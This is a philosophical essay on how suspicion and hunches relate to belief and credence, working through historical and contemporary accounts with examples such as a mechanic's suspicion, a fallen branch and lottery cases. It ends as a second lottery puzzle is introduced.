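# Holding a Hunch Without Believing It: Belief, Credence and Suspicion

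## Belief, credence and suspicion

To suspect something is to lean towards it on slight evidence without treating the question as settled. A hunch is a suspicion whose grounds the person cannot fully state. People often say they suspect something while denying that they believe it. For example, a mechanic listens to a car that keeps stalling and suspects the fuel pump. If the owner asks whether she believes the pump is at fault, she says no, because she has not opened it up and it could be the wiring. Can a person reasonably say "I suspect it, but I don't believe it"?

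That question involves three issues. The first is the psychological issue of whether there is a state of mind that falls short of belief but amounts to more than having no view. The second is whether someone in that state is being rational or has merely failed to make up her mind. The third is verbal, since the answer depends partly on what "believe" and "suspect" mean in ordinary English. People can agree about one of these and disagree about the others. For example, a philosopher might grant that the mechanic's state of mind is sensible but hold that she misdescribes it, because she has a weak belief. In *The relationship between belief and credence* (2020), a survey of the field, Elizabeth Jackson warns in particular against confusing claims about the attitudes people have with claims about those they ought to have.

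The verbs people ordinarily use are an unreliable guide to their psychological states. In preliminary studies by Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo, which Jackson describes in *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, participants read about a man named John who had strong evidence for a claim, then filled in the missing verb in a sentence about John and the claim. They were more likely to write that he "believes" it in a religious setting and that he "thinks" it in a matter-of-fact one. So the mechanic may say "I don't believe it" partly because "believe" is an odd verb to use about a fuel pump. "Doubt" is an even less reliable guide. Guilielmo (2024), in *Doubt and suspension*, points out that someone who doubts that ghosts haunt the house will answer "no" or be inclined to, while someone who is in doubt about whether ghosts haunt it cannot answer either way.

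### Belief, disbelief and suspension of judgment

Belief is, roughly, the attitude of taking a proposition to be true. To disbelieve a proposition is to believe its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* follows a long tradition in describing people who do neither as suspending judgment. Many epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge and rational belief) add that the person must have considered the question. On this view, someone who has never wondered whether Jack Ruby acted alone when he killed Lee Harvey Oswald is not suspending judgment about it.

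This threefold scheme has no separate category for suspicion. The mechanic has considered whether the pump is faulty and neither believes nor disbelieves it, so by definition she suspends judgment. Yet epistemologists usually describe suspension as a neutral attitude, and she is not neutral in the everyday sense. Whether she counts as suspending judgment therefore depends on what "neutral" means. Guilielmo takes it to mean only neither believing nor disbelieving, which allows a person to suspend judgment while leaning one way. But Guilielmo also argues that suspending judgment is the same as being in doubt, citing, among others, the philosopher Bernard Bolzano, who held that we are in doubt when a proposition seems just as probable to us as its opposite. If suspension requires that even balance, the mechanic is not suspending judgment, and her attitude needs another category.

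### Credence and the betting measure

Belief, disbelief and suspension are coarse categories. Jackson believes both that she will go to the gym later today and that the sun will rise tomorrow, but she is much less sure of the gym. Philosophers describe this difference in terms of credence, a person's degree of confidence in a proposition on a scale from 0 to 1. Jackson puts her credence at about 0.8 for the gym visit and about 0.9999 for the sunrise. The mechanic's credence that the pump is faulty might be 0.4.

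Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who did much to found the theory in the twentieth century, used betting to explain where these numbers come from. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in rain values the ticket at 0.8 × $1, or $0.80. She expects to gain by buying it for less or selling it for more. Her credence can therefore be worked out from the price at which she would be willing to do either. If that price is $0.10, her credence in rain is 0.1. Strictly, the stakes should be in units of what she values, since a dollar may matter more to her in some circumstances than in others. The method is useful for hunches because a person who cannot explain why she suspects something may still be able to name a price.

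De Finetti held that a credence is nothing more than such betting behaviour, while Ramsey used betting only to measure it. De Finetti's stronger claim has not held up well. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagined a Zen monk who looks across a valley, confident that the mountain on the far side is Everest and not K2. He has no preferences about anything, so he favours no bet over any other, and his credences cannot be worked out from his bets. Yet he plainly has credences. The claim also has trouble with ordinary people, since some dislike risk and some object to gambling on principle. Preferences can also be misleading evidence of what someone thinks. In an example that Jackson takes from Meacham and Weisberg, plenty of people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. It would be a mistake to infer that they think the insect is dangerous.

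A more elaborate version of the approach derives credences from a person's whole pattern of preferences. It works only if the pattern is orderly. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, for instance, and real people's preferences don't always meet such conditions. The approach still has defenders. Elliott, in *Betting against the Zen Monk* (2019), notes that philosophers now often dismiss it out of hand because of cases like the monk's. Those cases are a stronger objection to defining credence by betting than to measuring it that way, and Jackson concludes that betting remains a useful if imperfect guide. Many epistemologists now think of credence as something close to being more or less confident, which can be irrational and can also be vague. Hardly anyone, for example, would have a credence of exactly 0.648 that the neighbours have a can of tuna, even after long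 thought.

Early writers assumed that credences obey the laws of probability by nature. The more common view today is that a rational person's credences obey these laws, but actual people's credences often violate them. Two of these laws matter for what follows.

The credences that a rational person gives to a proposition and to its negation sum to 1. If the mechanic's credence that the pump is faulty is 0.4, her credence that it is sound must be 0.6. So she suspects the pump while thinking it more likely than not that it is sound. Her suspicion can still be reasonable. If she gives the wiring 0.2 and spreads the remaining 0.4 thinly over half a dozen other faults, the pump is the most likely single fault and the sensible place to look first.

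The other law is that a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts. The pump is faulty in every situation where it is faulty *and* the last garage fitted it badly, so the longer story has a probability of at most 0.4. If she thinks bad fitting would account for only half of such faults, the probability is 0.2. Adding detail to a suspicion tends to make it more gripping, even though each new detail either lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged.

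### Aquinas and Locke on degrees of assent

Philosophers ranked these states of mind long before anyone assigned numbers to them. In the thirteenth century, Aquinas explained belief in *The Summa Theologica* (second part of the second part, question 2, article 1) by comparing it with related states. A person who doubts inclines to neither side of a question. One who suspects inclines to one side, but "on account of some slight motive", while one who holds an opinion does so "yet with fear of the other". One who believes "cleaves firmly to one side", though without the clear sight of the truth that comes with knowledge.

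Suspicion and opinion are easy to confuse because both involve leaning toward one answer with some reservation. Aquinas distinguishes them in the foreword to his commentary on Aristotle's *Posterior Analytics*. Someone with an opinion has settled completely on one side but fears that the other may be right, while someone with a suspicion is only more inclined to one side than the other. Aquinas assigns opinion to dialectic, the art of arguing from probable premises, and suspicion to rhetoric. By his standard, the mechanic has a suspicion, which would become an opinion once she was ready to say "it's the pump" while still worrying about the wiring.

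In *Quaestiones disputatae de veritate*, q. 14, Aquinas explains the states on the list by what moves the mind. In doubt, either nothing moves it or the considerations on each side seem equal. In opinion, something moves it towards one side without settling the matter. In knowledge, the truth of the proposition settles it, either at once or through a proof. In belief, the evidence is not enough to settle the matter, and the will does so because of something "sufficient to move the will but not sufficient to move the intellect". The states therefore do not quite form a single scale on which the evidence improves from doubt up to belief. Aquinas's everyday example of belief is taking a man's word because it seems proper or beneficial to do so, though his main concern is religious faith.

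In reply to an objection, Aquinas says "certitude" can mean either how firmly a person holds to a proposition or how evident the proposition is to that person. He ranks faith above scientific knowledge in firmness but below it in evidentness, so no single number can record both rankings.

A defender of credence can reply that the number measures only how firmly someone holds a proposition, while the strength of the evidence determines what the number *ought* to be. This accounts for the jealous husband who is sure of his wife's affair because of one late train, since his credence is high when it should be low. The reply works less well for Aquinas's believer, who holds a proposition with absolute firmness but continues to inquire into it and can even feel drawn towards its opposite. Absolute firmness would be a credence of 1, and someone with that credence would seem to have nothing left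 to inquire about.

Guilielmo, drawing on the scholastic tradition that followed Aquinas, gives two examples of doubt that raise a related difficulty. Kate looks at a photograph of a large crowd and is asked whether the number of people in it is odd or even, but she has nothing to go on. Edmund sees a figure in a shop window and cannot tell whether it is a man or a dummy, because he has evenly balanced reasons for each answer. It would be natural to give both of them a credence of 0.5, but that would not distinguish having no evidence from having evenly matched evidence. The same problem arises with suspicion. One mechanic may arrive at a credence of 0.4 from good repair records for that model of car, and another from a noise she half recognises. "Slight motive" fits only the second mechanic, although both have the same credence.

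One can accept all this without accepting Aquinas's theory of the will. But the word "belief" needs care, because it now covers far more than it did for him, including much that he would have called knowledge or opinion.

John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), brought the two measures back together with a rule: "Our assent ought to be regulated by the grounds of probability." Locke held that certain knowledge is scarce and that people must conduct most of their lives on what is merely probable. His chapter on probability gives two grounds for it, a proposition's fit with one's own experience and the testimony of others. When everyone's experience agrees, as with fire warming and iron sinking in water, assent rises to what Locke calls assurance. When experience shows only that something is usually true, and many trustworthy witnesses report a particular instance,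 assent rises to confidence. When experience and testimony clash, the mind has to weigh them, and the result may be "belief, conjecture, guess, doubt, wavering, distrust, disbelief". Locke thought it impossible to reduce these degrees of assent to precise rules.

Locke's list omits suspicion, though it includes conjecture and guess, which come close. Locke treats them as weaker forms of belief, so on his account a hunch looks like weak assent. He knew that people can hold beliefs more firmly than their evidence supports, and complained that those "most fierce and firm in their tenets" have examined them least. Aquinas accepted some firm assent that goes beyond what the believer can see to be true, but Locke treated firmness beyond the evidence as a fault in ordinary matters of probability.

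Locke was more lenient about people who cannot produce their reasons. He thought that nobody can keep every proof in mind, so it is enough to have examined a question fairly once and to remember the result. This rule covers someone who has forgotten her grounds, but it is less help to someone with a hunch, who may never have had her grounds laid out before her. Locke's rule leaves open whether she is entitled to any degree of assent on that basis.

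### Three views of how belief relates to credence

Current debate is mostly about whether belief and credence are one thing or two. A few philosophers deny that one of them exists. Richard Jeffrey, for example, was sympathetic to the idea that belief is a relic of folk psychology and that people have only credences. On that view, the mechanic would be right to say that she does not believe the pump is faulty, but only because nobody believes anything. Most philosophers in the field accept both attitudes and fall into the three camps that Jackson sets out.

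On the *credence-first* view, believing a proposition is having a credence in it above some threshold. (The Lockean thesis, which faces a problem with lotteries, is a different claim, about when belief is rational.) A hunch then seems to be a credence below the threshold, and it is reasonable whenever the evidence supports a credence of that size. Some philosophers set the threshold at 1, in which case many everyday convictions don't count as beliefs either. Others set it lower or let it vary with context. If it can drop below one half, as a few allow, the mechanic whose credence that the pump is faulty is 0.4 may believe that it is.

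The *belief-first* view instead treats a credence as a kind of belief, one about what is probable or what might be so. The mechanic's credence of 0.4 is her belief that there is a 40 per cent chance of a faulty pump or, more naturally, that the pump may well be the problem. On this view her hunch is an outright belief, and her remark to the owner is consistent because it concerns two propositions, that the pump may be faulty, which she believes, and that it is faulty, which she does not.

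*Dualists* hold that people have both beliefs and credences, and that neither reduces to the other. Many of them say that belief lets people with limited mental powers ignore small chances of error and reason as though a question were settled, while credence reflects those chances. On this view a hunch can be a credence without a belief. This resembles the credence-first account, but many dualists also allow a high credence without belief, so the mechanic could have a credence of 0.95 that the pump is to blame and still rationally not believe it. Dualists must then explain what belief contributes that a high credence does not. Dualism as it stands includes only belief and credence, so a dualist who thinks that suspecting the pump is more than having a middling credence about it will have to add another attitude.

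## A noise outside: what kind of state a hunch is

In *Having a Hunch* (2023), the philosopher Howard Sankey describes watching the news at home one evening when he heard a rustling outside, then a scraping, and finally a loud thud. He lives in a forest where eucalyptus trees sometimes drop large branches in the heat, and it had been hot. He had a strong hunch that a branch had fallen, but he was not certain, so he went out to look and found one in the paddock next door. Sankey asks what state of mind he was in before he saw the branch.

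He had considered other causes. A car had once gone into the ravine across the road, but this time he had heard no skidding tyres or breaking glass. An earthquake would have shaken the house. An asteroid was unlikely, as was a drop bear, a fictional relative of the koala said to fall on tourists. Sankey gives no numbers, but we can suppose that when he got up from his chair, his credence was 0.6 for a fallen branch, 0.2 for a car, and 0.2 for all other causes combined.

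This case is near the upper limit of what counts as a hunch. Sankey can state many of his grounds, such as the heat and the habits of the trees. He would find it harder to explain how he recognises the sound of a falling branch, which he had heard before. His credence is also higher than the mechanic's 0.4, so it is less obvious that he stopped short of believing it.

### A credence of 0.6

The simplest answer is that the hunch was the credence. This accounts for a good deal of what Sankey would do. He would pay up to $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if a branch had fallen, and he would change his mind by degrees as he learned more. Suppose he steps onto the drive and hears no engine and no voices. He thinks it would be that quiet only a quarter of the time after a car crash, but always after a fallen branch or any of the other causes. The car's share then falls from 0.2 to 0.05, and the three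 shares add up to 0.85. Dividing each by 0.85 makes them sum to 1 again, so his hunch about the branch strengthens from 0.6 to about 0.71, and the car's share becomes about 0.06.

But a number alone does not determine which credence is a hunch. If Sankey's credence in a car was 0.2, his credence that it was *not* a car was 0.8, which is higher than his credence in the branch. Yet it would be odd to say he had a hunch that it wasn't a car. A defender of this view can reply that a hunch must be about a specific answer to the question someone is asking, and that "not a car" is hardly an answer to "what was that?" This reply is reasonable, but it means that a hunch is a credence plus a relation to a question.

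The number also doesn't capture whether Sankey wants to find out. Another man with a credence of 0.6 might have ignored the noise. This is a less serious problem, because we can say the two men have the same hunch and differ only in curiosity.

### A belief about what is probable

Sankey's own answer is that his hunch was an outright belief that a branch had *probably* fallen, and that he suspended belief about whether one had fallen until he saw the branch.

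"Probably" fits a hunch held with a credence of 0.6, but it is too strong for weaker hunches such as the mechanic's. "Might" is too weak, because Sankey also believed that a car might have gone into the ravine and had no hunch that one had. So a belief about likelihood becomes a hunch somewhere between "might" and "probably", but Sankey, who calls his answer his "best stab", does not say where.

Moon and Jackson, in *Credence*, defend the general version of this answer, the belief-first view. On their account the belief is as precise or as vague as the confidence, so someone who is fairly sure of rain, with no number in mind, believes simply that rain is likely. If they are right, Sankey's credence and his belief about the probability are a single state, and the first two answers differ only over which description is more basic. (Only Moon actually holds the view. Jackson is a dualist who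 thinks that critics have dismissed it too quickly.)

The view depends on what "likely" means. David Christensen objected that if it refers to the person's own confidence, then a credence is a belief about a credence, which seems wrong. If it refers to how often something happens, then Sankey must have had a belief about what fraction of loud noises come from branches, and he need not have thought about that. Moon and Jackson reply that the word has another sense in ordinary English. Before doing the multiplication, someone may say it is very unlikely that 567 × 123 = 69,741, and afterward say it is very likely. The equation always holds, so "likely" here describes how well his evidence or knowledge supports it, not how often it is true. Moon and Jackson intend roughly this sense.

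They give several arguments for the view. It needs only one basic attitude, while dualism needs two. A person who thinks a branch is 0.6 likely will bet just as someone with a credence of 0.6 would. The view also explains why it sounds contradictory to say that Fred is confident of rain but doesn't believe that rain is likely. These last two points show only that the two states go together. In *On the Independence of Belief and Credence*, Jackson points out that a dualist could accept a perfect match between credences and beliefs about probability while denying that they are the same thing. Another argument gives a reason to identify them. Before he left the house, Sankey plausibly *knew* that it was probably a branch. Philosophers usually think that knowledge involves belief, so if his credence was a belief, it is easy to see how it could also have been knowledge.

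Keith Frankish raised the best-known objection, that young children and animals can be more or less confident without having any concept of probability. Moon and Jackson answer that the concept need not be sophisticated. A fairly young child can think that Sally is probably at the mall and couldn't be at the North Pole. They also borrow a remark from Seth Yalcin about his dog, "Fido thinks I might give him a bone", which few people would object to. Fido needs only a simple idea of what might happen, and he can have it without thinking about what is compatible with his evidence.

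Bees are a harder case. Suppose one spot has nectar nine times in ten and another five times in ten, and the bees always try the better spot first. They behave as if they were more confident of finding nectar there, but it is hard to believe they think the nectar is *probably* there. Moon and Jackson suggest that something in the bee's nervous system produces the behaviour, much as a person's hand jerks away from a hot stove before she has any view about the stove. On that interpretation, the bee has neither a belief about probability nor a credence.

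This reply is coherent, but it makes the view hard to test, because its defenders can say that any animal too simple to think "probably" is also too simple to be confident. Moon and Jackson do say what a critic would have to show, which is either that Fido lacks even a simple idea of "might" or that the bees' choices come from mental states of the bee and not from some mechanism inside it. Jackson lists the actions of children and animals among the dualist's reasons for thinking that people have credences as well as beliefs about probability.

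Another objection concerns evidence that is hard to read. In Moon and Jackson's example, a trustworthy genie tells a woman that her evidence either strongly supports or strongly opposes a claim. Similarly, suppose a tree surgeon who heard the same noise phones Sankey to say that the sounds settle whether it was a branch, but the line goes dead before he says which way. Sankey now thinks the sounds make a branch either very probable or very improbable, yet his credence may stay at 0.6. Moon and Jackson would reply that his total evidence includes the phone call, and that given all of it he still thinks a branch is 0.6 likely. That seems right for someone as reflective as Sankey, but it is less clear that everyone with a middling credence has a view about what their total evidence supports.

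### Inquiry and suspended judgment

Sankey reached his answer by disagreeing with Jane Friedman, who argues that anyone inquiring into a question is suspending judgment on it. Friedman's *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017) first distinguishes inquiry from the movements it involves. A detective and a trash collector may pick up the same items at a crime scene, but only the detective is trying to work out who did it. She concludes that every inquirer has some questioning attitude, such as curiosity. Sankey agrees with this part of her argument, and notes that he had walked around outside many times without inquiring into anything.

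Questioning attitudes clash with knowledge. It sounds absurd to say that you know who won the election but are curious about who won. But a person can do both, as when Friedman knows that her keys are in her tennis bag but spends 20 minutes wondering where they are because the knowledge has slipped her mind. So she takes the clash to be about what people ought to do, and proposes that someone who knows the answer to a question ought not to be inquiring into it.

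Friedman's main claim is that inquiring into a question involves suspending judgment on it. She infers this because she thinks it best explains the rule. Knowing an answer involves believing it, so if she is right, someone who inquires into what they already know both believes an answer and suspends judgment on the question. That is incoherent in much the same way as believing something and also believing its opposite.

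Friedman (2019), in *Inquiry and Belief*, extends the argument from knowledge to belief with three stories about the fictional detective Inspector Morse. In the first, he investigates a doctor's murder in the normal way. In the second, he killed her himself, and he visits the scene and questions people only to avoid suspicion. In the third, he puts on the same act because an enemy has implanted false memories that convince him he killed her. The deluded Morse is no more curious about who did it than the guilty one. Belief therefore closes a question even when it is false, whereas Friedman argues that a degree of confidence does not.

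Sankey objects that someone who inquires on a hunch does not, and should not, suspend every relevant belief. But he and Friedman disagree less than he suggests. Her argument requires him to suspend judgment on what made the noise, and he says he did. His belief that it was probably a branch does not fully answer that question, so her argument allows it.

Someone can lean one way and still suspend judgment, except on stricter views of suspension, such as one that requires the two sides to seem equally probable. Friedman calls suspension a neutral attitude, but she explains this neutrality partly as openness to further inquiry, and someone with a credence of 0.6 can be open in that sense. According to Jackson, Friedman thinks suspending judgment can be rational at any credence, even 0 or 1. Alan Hájek more cautiously associates suspension with middling credences, and 0.6 is middling.

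Double-checking is a more serious problem for Friedman. She gives an example herself in *Checking Again* (2019). Even if the doctors know that they have to amputate your right arm, you hope they will look at the chart before they start. Woodard (2024) argues in *Why Double-Check?* that people can rationally double-check what they already know, because they may want more than knowledge, such as certainty. Haziza (2023), in *Inquiring and Making Sure*, agrees that it can be rational to inquire into what you already know, but thinks that the double-checker is still aiming at knowledge, since she is making sure that she has it.

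Friedman has two replies. One is that inquiring into what you know is always inappropriate in some respect, though it may be appropriate in others. The other is that belief and checking alternate. You turn off the stove and believe it is off. On your way out you start to doubt it, so you reopen the question and suspend judgment, then you look at the dial and believe again. This describes an anxious cook well, but it is less convincing for a surgeon who reads the chart because it is on her checklist. If a nurse asked her halfway through reading it which arm needed surgery, she would say "the right" without hesitating, so she does not seem to have stopped believing it.

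Sankey says he went out to look because he had not made up his mind. But if the surgeon can check without giving up her belief, his going to look doesn't show that he lacked one. Perhaps he already believed, without much confidence, that a branch had fallen, and went out to make sure. Some philosophers would say so because they think a best guess is already a belief. His return at dawn doesn't settle the matter, because by then he knew what had made the noise and wanted to find out whether he could cut the branch up with his chainsaw or would need an arborist.

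Friedman also defends the reverse claim, that anyone who suspends judgment on a question has an inquiring attitude towards it. *Agnosticism, Inquiry, and Unanswerable Questions* (2019) offers as a counterexample someone who is agnostic but decides not to inquire because she thinks the question has no discoverable answer. *Suspension of Judgment Is a Question-Directed Attitude* (Friedman 2024) replies to similar cases by comparing suspension to curiosity, which can last a lifetime without leading to any investigation. Friedman adds that someone with no interest in the answer is not suspending judgment and has no attitude to the question. If Sankey had muttered "probably a branch" and gone back to the news without caring whether he was right, he would still have had the hunch, but by Friedman's standard he would not have been suspending judgment. A hunch therefore doesn't require suspension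 in her sense, even if the two often go together.

### A hypothesis that directs the search

Sankey says that the hunch prompted him to go outside and guided what he did there. In *Rational Hypothesis*, Palmira describes an attitude, which he calls hypothesis, whose main purpose is to guide inquiry in this way. A person with a hypothesis leans towards one answer and keeps leaning that way so that she can use the answer as a premise in further inquiry. Unlike a belief, a hypothesis does not settle the question. It also differs from acceptance, because a person cannot adopt a hypothesis at will or while leaning the other way.

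Palmira proposes that a hypothesis is rational when it meets two conditions. The person must have formed it in the best way feasible for her, and it must tend to lead to the best feasible steps towards an answer, such as gathering evidence. "Feasible" allows for human limits and for what other people are already doing. To show why the first condition is needed, she imagines two inquirers whose hypotheses both happen to help. Lucy chose hers because she could tell it had some merit, while Luke chose his because the papers had pretty graphs. Luke's hypothesis is not rational, even though it was just as useful.

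These conditions do not require enough evidence for belief, or even that the evidence favour the hypothesis. Palmira's reason is that people argue better for views they hold than for views they are merely considering, and that groups often do better when their members pursue different answers. Suppose that five neighbours hear the crash and four of them are searching the paddock. The fifth would add little by joining them, so the group may learn more if she pursues the car, despite its credence of only 0.2. If she leans towards the car, her hypothesis may be rational even though the evidence favours a branch. If she goes to the ravine just to cover the ground, she has no hypothesis in Palmira's sense.

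Nomy Arpaly objects to theories that judge a hypothesis by its results. Suppose that adopting a hypothesis would lead someone to work near a good sandwich shop, and that good sandwiches help her think. That wouldn't make the hypothesis rational. Palmira answers that eating lunch doesn't count, because only the methods distinctive of a field of inquiry do, such as running experiments in science.

Palmira's account fits long disputes between researchers better than it fits Sankey's evening. Sankey went up the drive because the sound seemed to come from there, and a man with no idea what had made the noise would have taken the same walk out of curiosity, so it is unclear how much the hunch guided him. The hunch also seems reasonable because of the heat and the sound, and it would have been just as reasonable if a sprained ankle had kept him in his chair. Palmira can reply that a hypothesis's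 rationality depends on what it *tends* to bring about, so one that leads nowhere on a particular night can still be rational. Even so, Sankey's evidence more naturally explains why his hunch was sensible.

### A stage in unfinished reasoning

The last answer classifies the hunch by when it occurs in reasoning. In *Suspension in Inquiry*, Staffel distinguishes transitional attitudes, which people form at the start or in the middle of their reasoning, from terminal attitudes, which they form as conclusions. A terminal attitude need not be a belief, since someone can conclude that the right credence is 0.6. It normally stays the same until new evidence arrives or the person reopens the question, and people act on it and assert it. Transitional attitudes shift as the reasoning continues, and people normally rely on them only if they are interrupted or run out of time. Staffel's book *Unfinished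 Business* (2025) develops the idea at greater length.

Staffel argues that the two kinds need different standards. In her example, Detective Fletcher is investigating a murder and expects a DNA result tomorrow that will probably be decisive, so she stops thinking about the case for the night. Her evidence already points to the gardener, and she would see this after another couple of hours' thought. It seems reasonable for her to be undecided. Yet on standard theories, her total evidence determines which attitude is justified, and it supports high confidence that the gardener did it. Staffel therefore proposes that a transitional attitude is rational "pro tem", or for the time being, under two conditions. The person must be using a permissible method, which rules out consulting only astrological data, and the attitude must suit the evidence she has considered so far and how she has considered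 it.

The quiet on Sankey's drive is a small version of the same case. Suppose he has stood there for ten seconds and heard no engine or voices, but has not yet thought about what this means for the car. His evidence supports a credence of about 0.71 in the branch, while his actual credence is still 0.6. By Staffel's standard, 0.6 is acceptable for now but would not be acceptable as his final view.

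Staffel thinks a regress follows if we try to keep a single standard by saying that Sankey gains new evidence when he notices what the quiet means. Suppose that a person is justified in believing something only if she sees that her total evidence supports it, and that seeing this adds to her evidence. She must then see that the enlarged body of evidence supports the belief, which adds to her evidence again, and so on without end.

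However, Sankey's hunch was probably not transitional by the time he reached the door. Staffel separates two parts of inquiry, gathering information and working out what it supports. Sankey had gone through the rival causes and given reasons against them. He seems to have finished working out what his evidence supported, but he had not yet looked at the paddock. If so, the credence of 0.6 was the conclusion of his reasoning even though his inquiry was unfinished. Staffel's description better fits the first seconds after the thud, when "a branch?" had come to mind but he had not yet thought about cars.

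### Telling the four answers apart

On all four answers, Sankey could lean towards the explanation that the branch had fallen without yet believing it, and could reasonably go and look. The answers can overlap, since a credence can be transitional and a person with a hypothesis will usually have some credence in it. But the answers lead to different expectations about what people will do and say.

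Sankey might keep thinking for five more minutes without hearing anything new. If his hunch was transitional, it may well change, but if it was his conclusion, it should stay the same. He might also search differently from a neighbour who has the same credences but no hypothesis. Sankey might first check the trees for a fresh break, while the neighbour looks at whatever is nearest. If people with equal credences regularly searched in such different ways, there would be more to a hunch than a credence.

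A credence is harder to separate from a belief about probability, because the two lead to the same bets. The most direct evidence would come from small children. If a child showed degrees of confidence before having any grasp of "might" or "probably", Moon and Jackson would have to give up their view or deny that the confidence was really the child's.

If Sankey had found a car in the ravine and no branch, he would naturally have said that his hunch was wrong. Yet if the hunch was a belief that a branch had *probably* fallen, it was correct, because that was probable on the evidence he had indoors. Similarly, one dry day proves a hunch that it would rain wrong, but it doesn't prove a forecast of a 60 per cent chance of rain wrong. Sankey could reply that people use "wrong" loosely here. A bare credence of 0.6 fits this way of talking little better, since it is no more true or false than the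 forecast. Palmira's hypothesis fits it best, because it is a leaning towards the claim that a branch fell, which would have been false.

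## Two lotteries: why probability alone does not settle belief

If a best guess is a belief, then before Sankey left his chair he believed that a branch had fallen, and the mechanic may believe that the pump is faulty. Lotteries are a good test of this idea because everyone can agree on the probabilities. If two people know all the odds and still disagree about what it is reasonable to believe, they must disagree about belief itself.

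### The favourite with 48 tickets

Holguín (2022), in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, describes a lottery with 100 tickets. A has bought 48 of them, and 52 other people have one each. If someone asks who you think will win, "A" is a good answer, since A is 48 times as likely to win as anyone else. Yet A will probably lose. So it seems a person can reasonably think something while having a credence of only 0.48 in it.

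The credence can be much lower. If A holds 10 of 1,000 tickets and 990 other people hold one each, the credence that A will win is 0.01, but Holguín finds "I think A will win" just as acceptable. He concludes that no credence above zero is too low.

People may say "A" just to be cooperative, since "Who do you think will win?" presupposes that they think someone will. But they aren't so cooperative when asked "Who are you sure will win?", to which the natural answer is "No one". Holguín adds that "I think A will win" is also fine to say when nobody has asked.

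This shows something about thinking, but extending it to belief takes a further argument. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016), in *Belief is weak*, argue that in the everyday sense, believing something requires only thinking it likely. Much of their evidence comes from how we use the verb "believe". "It's raining, but I'm not sure it's raining" sounds wrong, but "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure" sounds fine. Believing therefore seems to take less evidence than asserting. It is also hard to find a case where someone thinks something without believing it. Holguín points out that it makes little sense to say that your friends think you are a good person but your mother *believes* you are, whereas the contrast is clear if she is *sure* you are.

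Another argument concerns negation. "I don't think she's coming" usually means "I think she's not coming", and "believe" works the same way, but "I'm not certain she's coming" does not mean "I'm certain she's not". Hawthorne and colleagues noticed that verbs for weaker attitudes, such as "want", tend to behave like "think", while verbs for stronger ones, such as "need", do not. This is limited evidence, and Rothschild has since called it merely suggestive.

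They also suggest, more tentatively, that suspecting something may involve thinking it. They find it odd to say that Tim suspects John stole the painting but doesn't think he did. If they are right, the mechanic's "I suspect it, but I don't believe it" is close to a contradiction.

### Belief as a guess

Holguín's theory is that to think something is to guess that it is the answer to the question at hand. Whether it is reasonable to think something therefore depends on how that answer compares with its rivals. Suppose an expert tells you that three horses, A, B and C, have chances of 40, 35 and 25 per cent. You may reasonably think that A will win. If a better-informed expert then gives you chances of 45, 50 and 5 per cent, you should stop thinking so, even though your credence in A has gone up. A simple threshold cannot explain this, because 45 per cent passes any threshold that 40 per cent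 passes.

A guess can include more than one possible winner. Suppose horses A to D have a 35, 30, 20 and 15 per cent chance of winning, respectively. You could guess A, guess A or B, rule out only D, or say you have no idea. But it would be strange to guess "A or C" while having no view on whether it will be A, because that skips B, which is more likely than C. Holguín's rule is that every answer a guess includes must be more probable than every answer it leaves out. He thinks people choose within those limits, as they choose heads or tails when asked to guess a coin toss. Two people with the same credences can therefore think different things without either making a mistake.

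If thinking is believing, many hunches are beliefs. Sankey's best guess was the branch, with a credence of 0.6, and the mechanic's was the pump, with a credence of 0.4. But under the theory, the mechanic can deny that she believes it in two ways. She may have declined to choose an answer, which is always allowed. She may also be answering a different question. If the question is which part is faulty, her best guess is the pump. If it is whether the pump is faulty, which is what the owner asked, her best guess is no, since her credence that it is sound is 0.6. Sankey can't use this second reason, because a branch was his best guess on either question.

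### Stronger ways to talk about belief

Clarke (2022), in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, accepts for the sake of argument that "believe" and "think" are weak, but denies that the everyday concept of belief must therefore be weak. He tests four other English expressions for belief: "has concluded that", "is satisfied that", "holds that" and "maintains that". All four behave like strong verbs. If Tim hasn't concluded that a right turn is legal, it doesn't follow that he has concluded it is illegal. And it sounds fine to say that he suspects the turn is illegal but hasn't concluded that it is. But the expressions don't require certainty, since Tim can conclude something without being certain of it.

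This gives the mechanic a better way to say what she means. "I suspect the pump, but I haven't concluded that it's the pump" is clear and consistent. A critic might object that "concluded" describes a belief plus the way the person reached it, and that "maintains" describes what someone says. Clarke answers the first point by saying that the strong everyday notion of belief may well be complex. He answers the second by saying that if belief and assertion are as closely connected as he thinks, words for one will naturally serve for the other. That reply won't persuade someone who doubts the connection, so "concluded" and "satisfied" are his better examples.

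He also questions the evidence that belief is weak. People often use "I think" as a hedge, so "I think it's raining" may be a cautious way of saying that it's raining rather than a report about the speaker's mind. The usual examples are also about races, elections and the weather, where nobody expects more than a guess. They show that people sometimes guess, but not that belief is never more than guessing.

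Clarke then challenges the guessing theory with a half-remembered story about two baseball podcast hosts. One asks the other what a celebrated young player will do in his first turn at bat. The second host just lists percentages for the outcomes. The first host guesses a walk, which is not the most likely outcome. That guess is irrational under Holguín's rule. Clarke can see why someone would say that the probabilities are all there is and that adding a guess is a mistake. But if guessing is reasonable at all, he doesn't see why the guess has to be the most likely outcome.

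Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, holds that to believe something outright is to be disposed to rely on it as a premise when deciding what to do. Weak belief involves little such reliance. If your credence in a dry day slips from 0.51 to 0.49, on a weak view you go from believing it will be dry to believing it won't, but you would plan for both kinds of weather either way. Weak belief also makes it hard to see how a false belief is a mistake, since someone with a credence of 0.51 in a dry day need not have got anything wrong if it rains.

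Williamson compares "believe" with "red" to explain why "I think A will win" sounds so natural. If someone asks which of several apples is red and all but one are green, you might pick the remaining one even if it is reddish-yellow and you wouldn't normally call it red. Similarly, when someone asks "Who do you think will win?", you pick the answer that comes closest to being something you believe. Williamson suggests that when the context involves no comparison, the standard is outright belief. This explains the data about as well as Holguín's theory does, and it allows the mechanic's remark to be true. However, like Hawthorne and colleagues, Williamson finds it odd to contrast "suspect" with "think", for example by saying that Mary suspects it will rain but John thinks it will.

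### A hundred tickets, one winner

The second lottery has 100 tickets, exactly one of which will win, and you hold one ticket. Your credence that your ticket will lose is 0.99. May you believe that it will lose?

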